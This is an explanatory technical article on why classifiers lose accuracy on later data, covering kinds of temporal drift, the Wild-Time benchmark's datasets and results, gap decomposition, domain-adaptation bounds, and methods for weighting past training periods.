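# Why classifiers lose accuracy on future data: temporal drift, average and worst-case measures, and methods that narrow the gap

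## What temporal drift is and how future accuracy is tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a headline to a newspaper section. It learns from past examples, and people then use it on examples created later. Temporal drift is change over time in the inputs, the labels, or the relation between them. Drift can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network on American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1970 to predict whether each was labeled male or female. The network was correct on 98% of other portraits from those decades, but on about 80% of portraits from 1971 to 2013.

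Wild-Time is a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets with rules for testing on them, and later studies still use its data and terms. A training set is the examples a network learns from, and a held-out set is the examples experimenters keep back and use only for scoring. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's guess matches the recorded label. A period is one time slice of a dataset, here a year. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training periods. Future accuracy, which many papers call "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" accuracy, is accuracy on examples from later periods. The gap is in-distribution accuracy minus future accuracy, about 18.5 percentage points for these portraits.

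Training starts from random network parameters and uses the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Yao and colleagues trained with three seeds and averaged the results. Future accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across seeds, compared with 1.4 for in-distribution accuracy, so the 80% is an average of results that varied fairly widely.

The training method was the ordinary one, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training set as small as possible:

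(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i its label, f_θ the network, n the number of examples, and ℓ the loss, a penalty for bad guesses. The formula does not include the date of an example, so a portrait from 1931 counts as much as one from 1969.

### Three ways for data to change

P_t(x, y) is the probability of drawing input x with label y in period t. A training set that spans several periods is a sample from a mixture, P_train = Σ_t λ_t P_t, where the weights λ_t add up to 1. The test data come from another mixture, P_test = Σ_t μ_t P_t. For the portraits, λ_t is zero after 1970 and μ_t is zero up to 1970. If every P_t were the same, the weights would make no difference and any gap would be due to chance. Drift means that some of the P_t differ, though two neighbouring years may well have the same distribution.

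P_t(x, y) equals P_t(x) · P_t(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input. It also equals P_t(y) · P_t(x | y), the share of each class times the distribution of inputs within that class. The usual names for kinds of shift refer to these factors.

Covariate shift is a change in P_t(x) while P_t(y | x) stays fixed. New kinds of input appear, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Hairstyles are an obvious example in the yearbooks. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected the photographs and, in *A Century of Portraits*, used an algorithm to find the women's hairstyles most typical of each decade. It found finger waves for the 1930s, bubble cuts and "winged" flips for the 1960s, and long straight hair for the 2000s. The population photographed also changed, as the share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose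 from under 10% in the early 1900s to almost 50% by the end of the 1960s. In text, covariate shift often appears as new topics. Among Wild-Time's sample headlines, one from the training years is about the failure of Mitt Romney's campaign app, and one from the test years is about a Tesla crash and the car's Autopilot. The headlines have no words in common, but an editor in any year could file both under technology.

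Label shift is a change in P_t(y) while P_t(x | y) stays fixed. Misra (2022), in *News Category Dataset*, compared the output of the American news site HuffPost in two years. In 2013 the site concentrated on wellness, parenting and beauty, and by 2017 its focus had moved to politics, world news and entertainment. For an image example, suppose the task on the yearbooks were to tell whether a pupil is smiling. Ginosar and colleagues measured the curve of the lips and found that smiles became more common and more intense over the century, with a dip between the 1950s and the 1960s. The class "smiling" would therefore gain share. (Since the smiles also grew wider, P_t(x | y) would not stay perfectly fixed. Real examples are seldom pure.)

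Label shift can change the best guess for an ambiguous input even though the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of business headlines and 1% of politics headlines. If the two sections are equally large, a headline with that word is twice as likely to belong to business. If politics grows to four times the size of business, the same headline is twice as likely to belong to politics. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(x | y) can stay the same while P(y | x) changes.

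Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label that changes in class sizes alone cannot explain. The same input now has a different correct label. Yao and colleagues give the example of the phrase "neural network attack" on arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers. The phrase was at first popular in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning, so the most likely category for a title containing it changed. Some of this change could be label shift, if machine learning simply grew faster than security. Satellite images give a clearer example. Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Functional Map of the World* that buildings can change purpose during their lifetime. A warehouse converted into flats may keep its roof and so look much the same from above, even though its correct label has changed.

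Holzinger and Colletti (2026) remark in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of drift usually occur together, and Yao and colleagues found that class shares change over time in every Wild-Time classification dataset. It can also be hard to tell the kinds apart. In one form of concept shift, the distribution of the inputs alone stays exactly the same, so detecting the change requires new labels. Terminology also varies. Holzinger and Colletti use "concept drift" for any change in P_t(y | x), while *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) uses it for change from any cause and reserves "temporal distribution shift" for change that comes with time.

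### One cut-off or many

Suppose a dataset is divided by year, from year 1 to year 7. A fixed split has a single cut-off date, such as the end of year 4, and the test runs as follows.

1. Set aside a random 10% of the examples from each of years 1 to 4 as the held-out set.
2. Train the network on the other 90%.
3. Score it on the held-out examples of each year and average the four scores. This is the in-distribution accuracy.
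4. With no further training, score it on all the examples of year 5, then of year 6, then of year 7.

If average held-out accuracy is 90% and accuracy in the later years is 84%, 80% and 76%, the average future accuracy is 80%, the gap is 10 points, and the worst-period accuracy is 76%. Experimenters must also choose training settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Yao and colleagues chose theirs by repeated trials on held-out data from the training years, so later data did not influence them.

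Later data influenced the choice of cut-off. Yao and colleagues considered cut-offs that left between 40% and 80% of the data for training, ran ERM with each, and kept the one with the largest gap. They also included only datasets in which accuracy dropped substantially, but not suddenly, between past and future. Both choices make sense for a benchmark that tests methods for closing the gap. A Wild-Time gap is therefore the largest that the candidate cut-offs produced, on data chosen for having one. Someone who sets the date for other reasons would probably see a smaller gap, and the benchmark cannot show how common drift is.

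Stream evaluation moves the cut-off forward instead. With a look-ahead of two years on the same timeline, the experimenter trains the network on year 1 and scores it on years 2 and 3, then updates it on year 2 and scores it on years 3 and 4, and so on up to an update on year 5 and scores on years 6 and 7. These five rounds give ten scores, compared with three from the fixed split. The experimenter can average all ten, or average only the lower score from each round. In Wild-Time the look-ahead is ten years for the yearbooks, six for satellite images and scientific titles, and three for headlines. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a paper on networks that keep learning from new images, recommends the same kind of test, partly because today's test set can serve as tomorrow's training set.

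A fixed split simulates a system that its owners install and leave unchanged for years, while stream evaluation simulates one that they update on a schedule. Because stream evaluation tests only a few periods ahead, it provides little information about performance after updates stop.

Holzinger and Colletti use a method related to stream evaluation. For each period, they train a separate network on all the data up to that period, then score it on every period, past and future. Seven years of data would give 49 scores, 21 of them on future years. Their in-distribution figure averages scores on the last training period only, whereas Yao and colleagues average over all the training periods, so the two papers' gaps are different quantities even on the same portraits.

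### Why a random split hides drift

Experimenters usually test a classifier by shuffling all the examples, regardless of date, and keeping a random portion, such as a fifth, for testing. On the seven-year timeline, the training and test sets then both contain years 1 to 7 in roughly the same proportions. In the notation above, λ_t equals μ_t for every t, so the two mixtures are identical however much the years differ from one another. The network is therefore tested on examples from year 7 after training on other examples from that year, whereas a system in use has no training examples from the future.

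*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes the problem for readings from a ship. Under a random split, the training set contains readings taken just before and after nearly every test reading, so the score measures interpolation between known conditions. Reshuffling the data does not fix this, and ten new shuffles gave almost the same score each time because they all had the same flaw.

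Results on text are similar. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) took three tasks with dated examples (predicting emojis in tweets, writing headlines and sorting news by genre) and held back the newest data. In all three, random splits of the older data gave a better score than the newest data did. But the gap can vary, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), which tests models that predict clicks, the random split's advantage changed from one test day to the next and reversed on some days. The random split also had more training rows, which may account for part of its lead.

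Mixing periods is useful as a control. Future accuracy could be low because the later examples are harder, such as blurrier photographs, and not because anything drifted. To check, Yao and colleagues trained a second network on data from all periods and tested it on the same later examples. If those examples were harder, the second network should do badly too. The control is reliable only if the test excludes the later examples used for training. Yao and colleagues may not have excluded them, since they describe a future test set that contains every example from the later years.

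### Four datasets that recur

Four of the Wild-Time datasets come up again and again in work on drift. The years below are those of the fixed split.

| Dataset | Input | Classes | Training years | Later years | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | School portrait | 2 sex labels | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 37,189 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 141,696 |
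| HuffPost | News headline | 11 sections | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 63,907 |
| arXiv | Paper title | 172 categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 2,057,952 |

**Yearbook.** Ginosar and colleagues gathered the portraits from scanned yearbooks that libraries had put online, and kept only those of pupils facing the camera. Yao and colleagues dropped the years before 1930, which have few portraits, and shrank the images to 32 by 32 grey pixels. Software sorted the faces by sex, and paid online workers settled the difficult ones. The labels are therefore based on how pupils looked, not on school records, and mistakes in them may also follow fashion. The published sizes appear to contain a small error, with the 828 portraits from 1970 counted on both sides of the cut-off.

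**FMoW-Time** takes its images from the collection of Christie and colleagues, which has over a million pictures from more than 200 countries. *WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, used part of that collection for a task organised by year and world region. Training and test images come from different places, so a network cannot succeed by recognising a site. This version, FMoW-WILDS, is still in use and is easy to confuse with FMoW-Time. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the later test set in FMoW-WILDS has 22,108 images and begins in 2016. FMoW-Time adds the 19,915 images from 2013 to 2015 that WILDS reserves for validation, so its future data start three years earlier. WILDS also scores networks on their worst world region, which combines a shift in time with a shift in place.

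**HuffPost.** Wild-Time includes only the news sections that appear in every year, such as business, crime, science, sports and travel. It leaves out politics, wellness and parenting, and with them most of the shift that Misra describes between 2013 and 2017. The last year, 2018, has 3,890 headlines, compared with 8,786 in 2017, because the site stopped keeping an extensive archive around May 2018. Misra recommends using 2012 to 2017 to study change over time, but Wild-Time uses 2018 as one of its three test years.

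**arXiv.** The task is to predict a paper's primary category from its title alone. The submitter chooses the category and arXiv's moderators confirm it (Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2019). Yao and colleagues sorted the papers by the date of their last update rather than their submission. As a result, the yearly count jumps from 69,400 titles in 2008 to 229,161 in 2009, then falls to 56,295 in 2010, which fits a mass update of old records better than a burst of research. Some titles in the "future" half may also belong to old papers with late revisions, which would make the future look more like the past than it really was.

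## Theory: why a model fitted to the past loses accuracy later

Training can work as intended and still produce a classifier that does badly on later data. Suppose a classifier sorts equal numbers of business and technology headlines using two cues. The stable cue is the headline's general vocabulary, which indicates the right section 80% of the time in every period. The period-specific cue is the company named in the headline, which indicates the right section 95% of the time in the training years but only 60% of the time later, when the same companies make news for other reasons.

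The company name predicts the wrong label for 5% of training headlines and the vocabulary for 20%, so with a reasonably large training set, ERM produces a classifier that relies on the company name. Its accuracy is 95% in-distribution and 60% on future data, a gap of 35 points. A classifier that used only the vocabulary would have scored 80% in both periods.

Letting the classifier combine the cues makes no difference here. Assume that, within each section, the two cues make errors independently. In the training years, the company name is then right and the vocabulary wrong on 19% of headlines, while the reverse is true on 4%. The best rule for those years therefore follows the company name whenever the cues disagree. More headlines from the same years would only make ERM more likely to learn this rule, but headlines from more varied years could change it. If a share s of the training set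 came from years like the later ones, the company name would be right on 95 − 35s percent of the set. Once s exceeded 3/7 (about 43%), this would fall below the vocabulary's 80%, and ERM would switch to the vocabulary.

A gap does not prove that ERM's rule was a bad choice, though. If company names still predicted correctly 85% of the time in later years, the gap would be 10 points, but ERM's rule would still be 5 points more accurate than one based on vocabulary.

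### New inputs or a changed relation

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for measuring how much of an accuracy gap is due to new kinds of input and how much to a changed relation between inputs and labels. One can compare the old and new relations only on inputs that occur in both periods, so the paper defines a shared distribution S over inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities in training and later. This density is high only where both p and q are high.

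Let R_P(x) be the expected loss on input x under the training period's labels, and R_Q(x) the expected loss on the same input under the later labels. The rise in average loss is then a sum of three differences:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first difference is large when inputs that were already difficult in training have become more common. The second holds the inputs fixed and changes only the labels, so it measures how the relation between inputs and labels has changed. The third is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

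For the headlines, with errors as the loss, the three parts are about 1.4, 26.4 and 7.1 points. The changed relation accounts for roughly 26 of the 35 points. The other 9 come from the larger share of headlines on which the two cues disagree, which rose from 23% in training to 44% later, because those headlines are harder to classify. So even when only one cue becomes less reliable, accuracy falls both because the relation changes and because the mix of headlines changes.

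No sample from S is available, so Cai and colleagues approximate one by reweighting the training and later data. They train an auxiliary classifier to distinguish training inputs from later ones. If the two sets are the same size, each example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the other set. Examples that the auxiliary classifier cannot assign to either set count the most. The method needs some labeled data from the later period, but less than training a new model would.

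One test of the method used census records to predict who has a job. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Part of the apparent change therefore came from leaving out education, which differed between the two states even among people who looked identical in the data.

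In another test, a model was trained on people aged 25 or under and scored on the whole population. It lost accuracy mainly because of unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same decomposition to census and traffic tables, mostly comparing one place with another. It examined 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, a changed relation accounted for over half of the drop (the paper gives 80% elsewhere). Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect missing columns here too. For a model that predicts income, adding a column for English-speaking ability cut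 the drop between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1.

The one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues featured gave a different result. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. A single pair of years is weak evidence about drift in general. Liu and colleagues also expect such changes to matter less for images and text, because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

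Cai and colleagues compared the training images in the WILDS satellite benchmark with its later test images, using the features in a network's next-to-last layer instead of raw pixels. For a network trained with ERM, the largest parts of the accuracy loss came from a shift in the features. They then tried domain-adversarial training (DANN), which uses unlabeled later images to learn features that look alike in both periods. This reduced the loss from shifted features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and the network did no better overall. Making two periods look alike can apparently discard information that the labels depend on. The mix of world regions also differed between the two sets of images, so time is not the only cause.

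### A bound on future error

The decomposition explains a loss after it has happened. A better-known piece of theory limits how large the loss can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source distribution S, from which the training data come, and a target distribution T. (S no longer means the shared distribution.) H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. For every classifier h in H,

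ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate on the source, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target. The distance d(S, T), called the HΔH-divergence, compares how often two classifiers in H disagree on inputs from S with how often they disagree on inputs from T. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair in H can produce. Estimating it requires inputs from both periods but no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in H is accurate in both periods.

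The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½ d(S, T).
3. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the distance, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

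In the headline example, if H contains only the two single-cue rules, the bound can be computed directly. The company-name rule has a source error of 5%. The two rules disagree on 23% of training headlines and 44% of later ones, so half the distance is 21%. The vocabulary rule's error is 20% on both sets, for a total of 40%, and the company-name rule's errors of 5% and 40% total 45%, so λ is 40%. The bound on the company-name rule's later error is therefore 5% + 21% + 40% = 66%. The actual error is 40%, so the bound holds, but it is no use as a forecast because even a coin flip would have an error of only 50%.

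The bound is usually this loose because it uses the pair of classifiers for which the shift is worst and adds up errors as if they never overlapped. It also contains λ, which nobody can calculate without labels from the later period, and anyone with enough of those labels could measure the accuracy directly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and treat λ as negligible in their own experiment.

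That experiment classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half. The experiment also left out the term that allows for estimating the distance from a finite sample. With 5,000 unlabeled reviews from each product type and 1,600 word features, that term would be about 9.7 at 95% confidence, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Product types farther from clothing did give higher error, so the bound ranked them correctly. It may therefore help in choosing between sources of training data, but it rarely predicts the size of a gap.

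### More data or fresher data

Going further back in time provides more examples, but from distributions that resemble the present less. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off for a stream with one example per time step, where neighbouring distributions differ by at most Δ. Training on the latest r examples gives an error, beyond that of the best available classifier, of at most the order of

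√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The square root is sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows, and rΔ is the error from stale data. The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is then of order (νΔ)^(1/3). If drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the bound on the error is half as large.

Earlier methods needed to know Δ in advance, which is seldom realistic, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window until the difference between the latest r examples and the latest 2r is too large to be sampling noise. With high probability, the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the one for the best window. But the guarantee is only for the distribution at the end of training. Under the same assumption about Δ, the distribution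 h steps later may differ by up to another hΔ.

A small calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a quantity that a model must estimate, such as the best cut-off for a score, follows a random walk. In each period it moves by a random step with mean 0 and variance 1. Each period's data give an unbiased estimate of its current value, with noise variance 4. Predicting the next period's value from the mean of the last k estimates gives an expected squared error of

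4/k + 1 + (k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k)

The 4/k is the noise variance left after averaging k independent estimates, and the 1 is the variance of the next step. The last term comes from steps inside the window. The most recent of these is missing from a fraction (k − 1)/k of the estimates, the one before it from (k − 2)/k, and so on. The squares of these fractions add up to the last term.

| Periods averaged (k) | Noise | Next step | Stale data | Total |
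|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.85 | 4.25 |

The best window is four periods. A window of ten is worse than a window of two, even though it uses five times as much data. If each period had four times as many examples, the noise variance would fall to 1 and the best window would shrink to two periods, so having more data per period makes it better to train only on recent periods. Averaging the parameters of several trained networks can also reduce the noise part. No amount of past data removes the constant 1, which becomes h for a prediction h periods ahead. In this model, error therefore grows steadily with distance from the training period, even if the modeler does everything right.

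Weights that decline gradually with age do slightly better than a sharp window. With a long history, the best weights in this example give the latest estimate about 39% of the total and each earlier estimate about 61% of the weight of the one after it. The expected squared error is then 2.56, compared with 2.88 for the four-period mean.

### Weighting past periods

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, extend this reasoning to the training of whole models. Their method, RIDER, replaces the ordinary average loss with a weighted one:

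Σ_k β_k · (average loss on the data from k periods before the target)

The weights β_k are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal weights pool the K past periods, weights that shrink by a constant factor gradually discount older periods, and setting β_1 = 1 uses only the latest period. The goal is to find the weights that minimize expected loss in the next period.

Jeong and colleagues assume that every period is a random distortion of one fixed parent distribution. They divide the parent into m equally likely pieces. In period t, the probability of piece j is multiplied by a random factor W_j^t, which averages 1. The factors for different pieces are independent, which they concede is a strong assumption. A single piece's factors may be correlated across periods, but the correlation depends only on how far apart the periods are. The distortion affects inputs and labels together, so the model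 does not separate covariate shift from concept shift. It represents the many small, unpredictable changes that remain after accounting for trends and seasons. The random walk above would violate these assumptions because it wanders ever further from its starting point.

Under this assumption, they show that for large samples the expected excess loss is proportional to

E[(W^(T+1) − Σ_k β_k W^(T+1−k))²] + Σ_k β_k² m/n_k

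where T is the last training period and n_k is the number of examples from k periods before the target. The expectation measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period, and the other sum is sampling noise. Most earlier results are upper bounds, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, but this is an equality. The constant of proportionality depends on the learning problem but not on the weights, so the best weights are the same for every model that meets the theorem's conditions. Those include a smooth loss with a well-defined best setting of the parameters. Neural networks generally lack one, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters and leaves the output the same.

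The familiar schemes turn out to be special cases:

- If sampling noise dominates, the best weights are proportional to the number of examples in each period, which amounts to pooling.
- If each period has ample data and its random factor depends directly only on the previous period's, with strength φ, the latest period gets weight φ and the rest is spread evenly over all periods. Using only the latest data is therefore close to optimal only when φ is close to 1.
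- If the random factors also carry over part of the previous period's shock, the best weights include a part that decays exponentially with age.

One can mix these three patterns and choose the proportions by cross-validation, which tests different mixes on data held out from training. Alternatively, one can choose summary statistics, such as the average of each input, and find the weights on earlier periods that best reproduce the statistics of later periods within the training data.

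Jeong and colleagues tested the mixture on the yearbook portraits. They took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained with eleven methods and trained a small new network on the last hidden layer's output, weighting the training data by year. Average future accuracy for the ERM networks rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 3.5 points to 0.8. Ten of the eleven methods improved, some only slightly. However, they compared the results only with the original networks, not with the same new layers trained on equally weighted years, so some of the gain may come from the extra layers. The retraining window was also at most 20 years, so it excluded the oldest portraits.

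Jeong and colleagues also tested RIDER on predicting numbers rather than classes. For the next day's volatility on 15 stock indices, it beat both pooling all the data and using only the latest ten weeks, but it was no better than ordinary exponential weights. They also used it to predict the length of New York taxi rides in December 2022 from the three previous Decembers, setting the weights by comparing November traffic speeds across the years. RIDER again beat both pooling and using only the latest year. It usually gave 2020 no weight and 2019 slightly more than 2021, presumably because of the pandemic. Weighting by recency assumes that newer data are more similar to the data being predicted, but here the oldest year was the most similar.

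### What past data cannot determine

All these results depend on an assumption about how drift will continue. In the headline example, the company name predicted the correct label 95% of the time throughout the training years. That accuracy could later stay at 95% or drop to 60%, and no analysis of the training set can show which will happen.

Even seeing the later inputs, without their labels, would not always be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the later inputs, all labelled 1. No input ever changes its label, so this counts as covariate shift, and the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable by the distance measure described earlier. Yet a classifier that is perfect on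 the training points is wrong on nearly all the later ones. λ is large because no simple cut-off suits both sets, but the training labels and later inputs do not reveal this. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and similar inputs alone.

Past data can be very informative if the learner makes a correct assumption about how the data change over time. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) considers a sequence of coin flips in which heads has probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Heads and tails are equally common overall, so ERM, which ignores time, does no better than chance however much past data it has. A learner that fits separate rules for odd and even steps approaches 80% accuracy because the alternation continues.

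Even full knowledge of a process sometimes doesn't allow accurate predictions far ahead. In another of their examples, a sequence of 0s and 1s switches value with probability 0.9 at each step. Someone who knows this can predict the next value with 90% accuracy, but the value ten steps ahead with only about 55%, and accuracy falls towards 50% further out.

One way to anticipate drift is to project it forward by assuming that the last change will repeat. If successive changes have equal variance and correlation ρ, this gives 2(1 − ρ) times the expected squared error of assuming no change, so projection helps only if ρ is above one half. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) reports ratios of 2.2 to 2.6 on records of changing networks, which means that changes tended to reverse, and projection made the predictions worse in every case. One can estimate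 ρ from this ratio in past periods, but relying on the estimate for the next period assumes that the drift will keep behaving as it has.

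## Benchmark tests with one split between past and future

Past data alone cannot show how much accuracy a classifier will lose, so researchers train it on the earlier part of an old dataset and measure the loss on the later part. Wild-Time set the pattern for tests with a single cut-off date. Yao and colleagues looked for datasets in which change is natural, gradual, and clearly reduces a classifier's accuracy. They chose five: the yearbook portraits, the satellite images, the HuffPost headlines, the arXiv titles, and a set of hospital records used for two prediction tasks.

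### Networks and training

Wild-Time uses backbones that were modest even for 2022. For the portraits, it uses a four-layer convolutional network (which scans an image with small filters) trained from scratch. For the satellite images, it uses DenseNet-121, a much deeper convolutional network pretrained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet. For headlines and titles, it uses DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on general text, with a new classification layer on top.

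Each network was trained for a fixed number of updates, each using a small random batch of training examples. The number of passes through the data is the number of updates times the batch size, divided by the size of the training set.

| Dataset | Backbone | Updates | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Four-layer convolutional network | 3,000 | 32 | 6.4 |
| FMoW-Time | DenseNet-121 | 3,000 | 64 | 2.5 |
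| HuffPost | DistilBERT | 6,000 | 32 | 5.4 |
| arXiv | DistilBERT | 6,000 | 64 | 0.4 |

The arXiv network was therefore trained on at most 38% of the titles in its training set, so removing titles should hardly change its accuracy. Yao and colleagues in effect tested this by repeating their experiments with a third of the usual training data. ERM's in-distribution accuracy on arXiv fell from 53.8% to 53.6%, and its future accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.1%.

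On the satellite images, the same cut lowered in-distribution accuracy by 6.3 points and future accuracy by 3.4, so the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.1. The network with the smaller gap was worse in both periods, which is a good reason never to report a gap without the two accuracies behind it. (On HuffPost, accuracy collapsed to 15.9% in-distribution and 12.3% on future data, not far above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 sections. A third of the training set is still almost 12,000 headlines, so the training itself probably failed.)

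A stronger backbone can raise future accuracy without any method for handling time. With ERM on the satellite images, Yao and colleagues got 48.0% from ResNet18, 52.9% from the deeper ResNet50 and 54.1% from DenseNet. On arXiv, replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Their comparison leaves out in-distribution accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed or in-distribution and future accuracy rose together.

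### ERM's losses on text and images

The scores below are averages over three random seeds. The last column divides the gap by in-distribution accuracy.

| Dataset | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Average future accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 | 18.9% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 | 6.9% |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 | 11.3% |
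| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 | 14.6% |

These gaps don't reliably rank how fast the four kinds of data change, because the tests cover very different lengths of time. Yearbook has the largest gap, and its later portraits extend 43 years past the cut-off. The gap on HuffPost is about half as large but appeared within three years. The gap on the satellite images may be small partly because the training set is recent. About 74% of it dates from 2010 to 2012, the last three training years, and the test ends in 2017.

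The apparent size of a loss also depends on how it is measured. On Yearbook, the error rate rose tenfold, from 2.0% to 20.5%. On the satellite images, it rose by about a tenth, from 41.9% to 45.9%. Yearbook has only two classes, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the network lost 39% of its advantage over guessing.

With only three seeds, a conventional 95% interval for the Yearbook future score, whose standard deviation across seeds was 6.2 points, extends about 15 points either way. The Yearbook gap is very probably real, but 18.49 is far too precise an estimate. The corresponding margins are 0.6 points for the satellite images, 2.9 for HuffPost and 2.4 for arXiv, all well below the gaps. These margins reflect only the randomness of training, because all the networks were tested on the same later years. They do not show how the networks would have done if those years had gone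 differently.

Another problem with the satellite scores is that the published descriptions conflict. Yao and colleagues assign the first 12 years to training and the last 4 to testing in one passage, but the first 11 to training and the last 5 to testing in another. Their image counts fit the second version, with training up to 2012. The leaderboard on Wild-Time's website, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, lists ERM's average future accuracy on these images as 51.99%, about 2 points below the paper's figure, and its worst-period accuracy as 48.79%, almost 3 points above the paper's figure. ERM's scores on the other tasks are the same in the paper and on the leaderboard.

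Seed noise cannot explain the difference between the two sets of scores, since the standard deviations for the average are under half a point. A constant error can't explain it either, because one number went down and the other went up. The scores may come from different test years or different training runs. Small changes in training matter a good deal on this data. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of the older WILDS benchmark, found that minor adjustments to training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. A 2-point gain over ERM on FMoW-Time therefore means little unless the same researchers trained both networks.

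### Whether the later examples are simply harder

To control for difficulty, Yao and colleagues trained a second network on all periods, and it closed most of the gap on each text and image dataset.

| Dataset | Future accuracy, trained on the past (%) | Future accuracy, trained on all periods (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 94.57 | 82% |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 57.80 | 93% |
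| HuffPost | 70.42 | 78.11 | 86% |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 52.12 | 79% |

If we take the control at face value, difficulty can explain only 0.3 to 3.4 points of each gap. Training on all periods lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2% on readmission prediction, one of Wild-Time's two hospital tasks, although Yao and colleagues report large gains on all of the benchmark's tasks.

The first Yearbook figure here also differs from theirs. Their comparison labels the network trained on the past as ERM and gives its accuracy as 81.98% on average and 69.62% in its worst year. Both numbers match their results for fine-tuning, which updates the network on each training year in order. ERM scored 79.50% and 63.09%. Someone probably copied the wrong row. The error makes the control look weaker than it was, with a rise of 12.6 points on Yearbook instead of the 15.1 points measured from ERM.

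A more serious worry is that the training and test data may overlap. If the second network trained on the usual 90% of each later year and Yao and colleagues then tested it on every example from those years, nine in ten test examples were also training examples, and some of the improvement could come from memorization.

How much memory would it take? Let m be the accuracy on test examples that were in the training set and a the accuracy on the rest. The reported score is then

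0.9m + 0.1a

Suppose that training on later headlines taught the HuffPost network nothing general, so that a stayed at 70.4%. An m of 79.0% would still produce the reported 78.1%, so the network would only have to be 8.5 points better on headlines it had trained on than on new ones. If it received the usual number of updates, it went through the merged training set about three times, and an advantage of that size is quite possible. For Yearbook, the same calculation requires an advantage of nearly 17 points, which is less plausible in such a small network but still possible.

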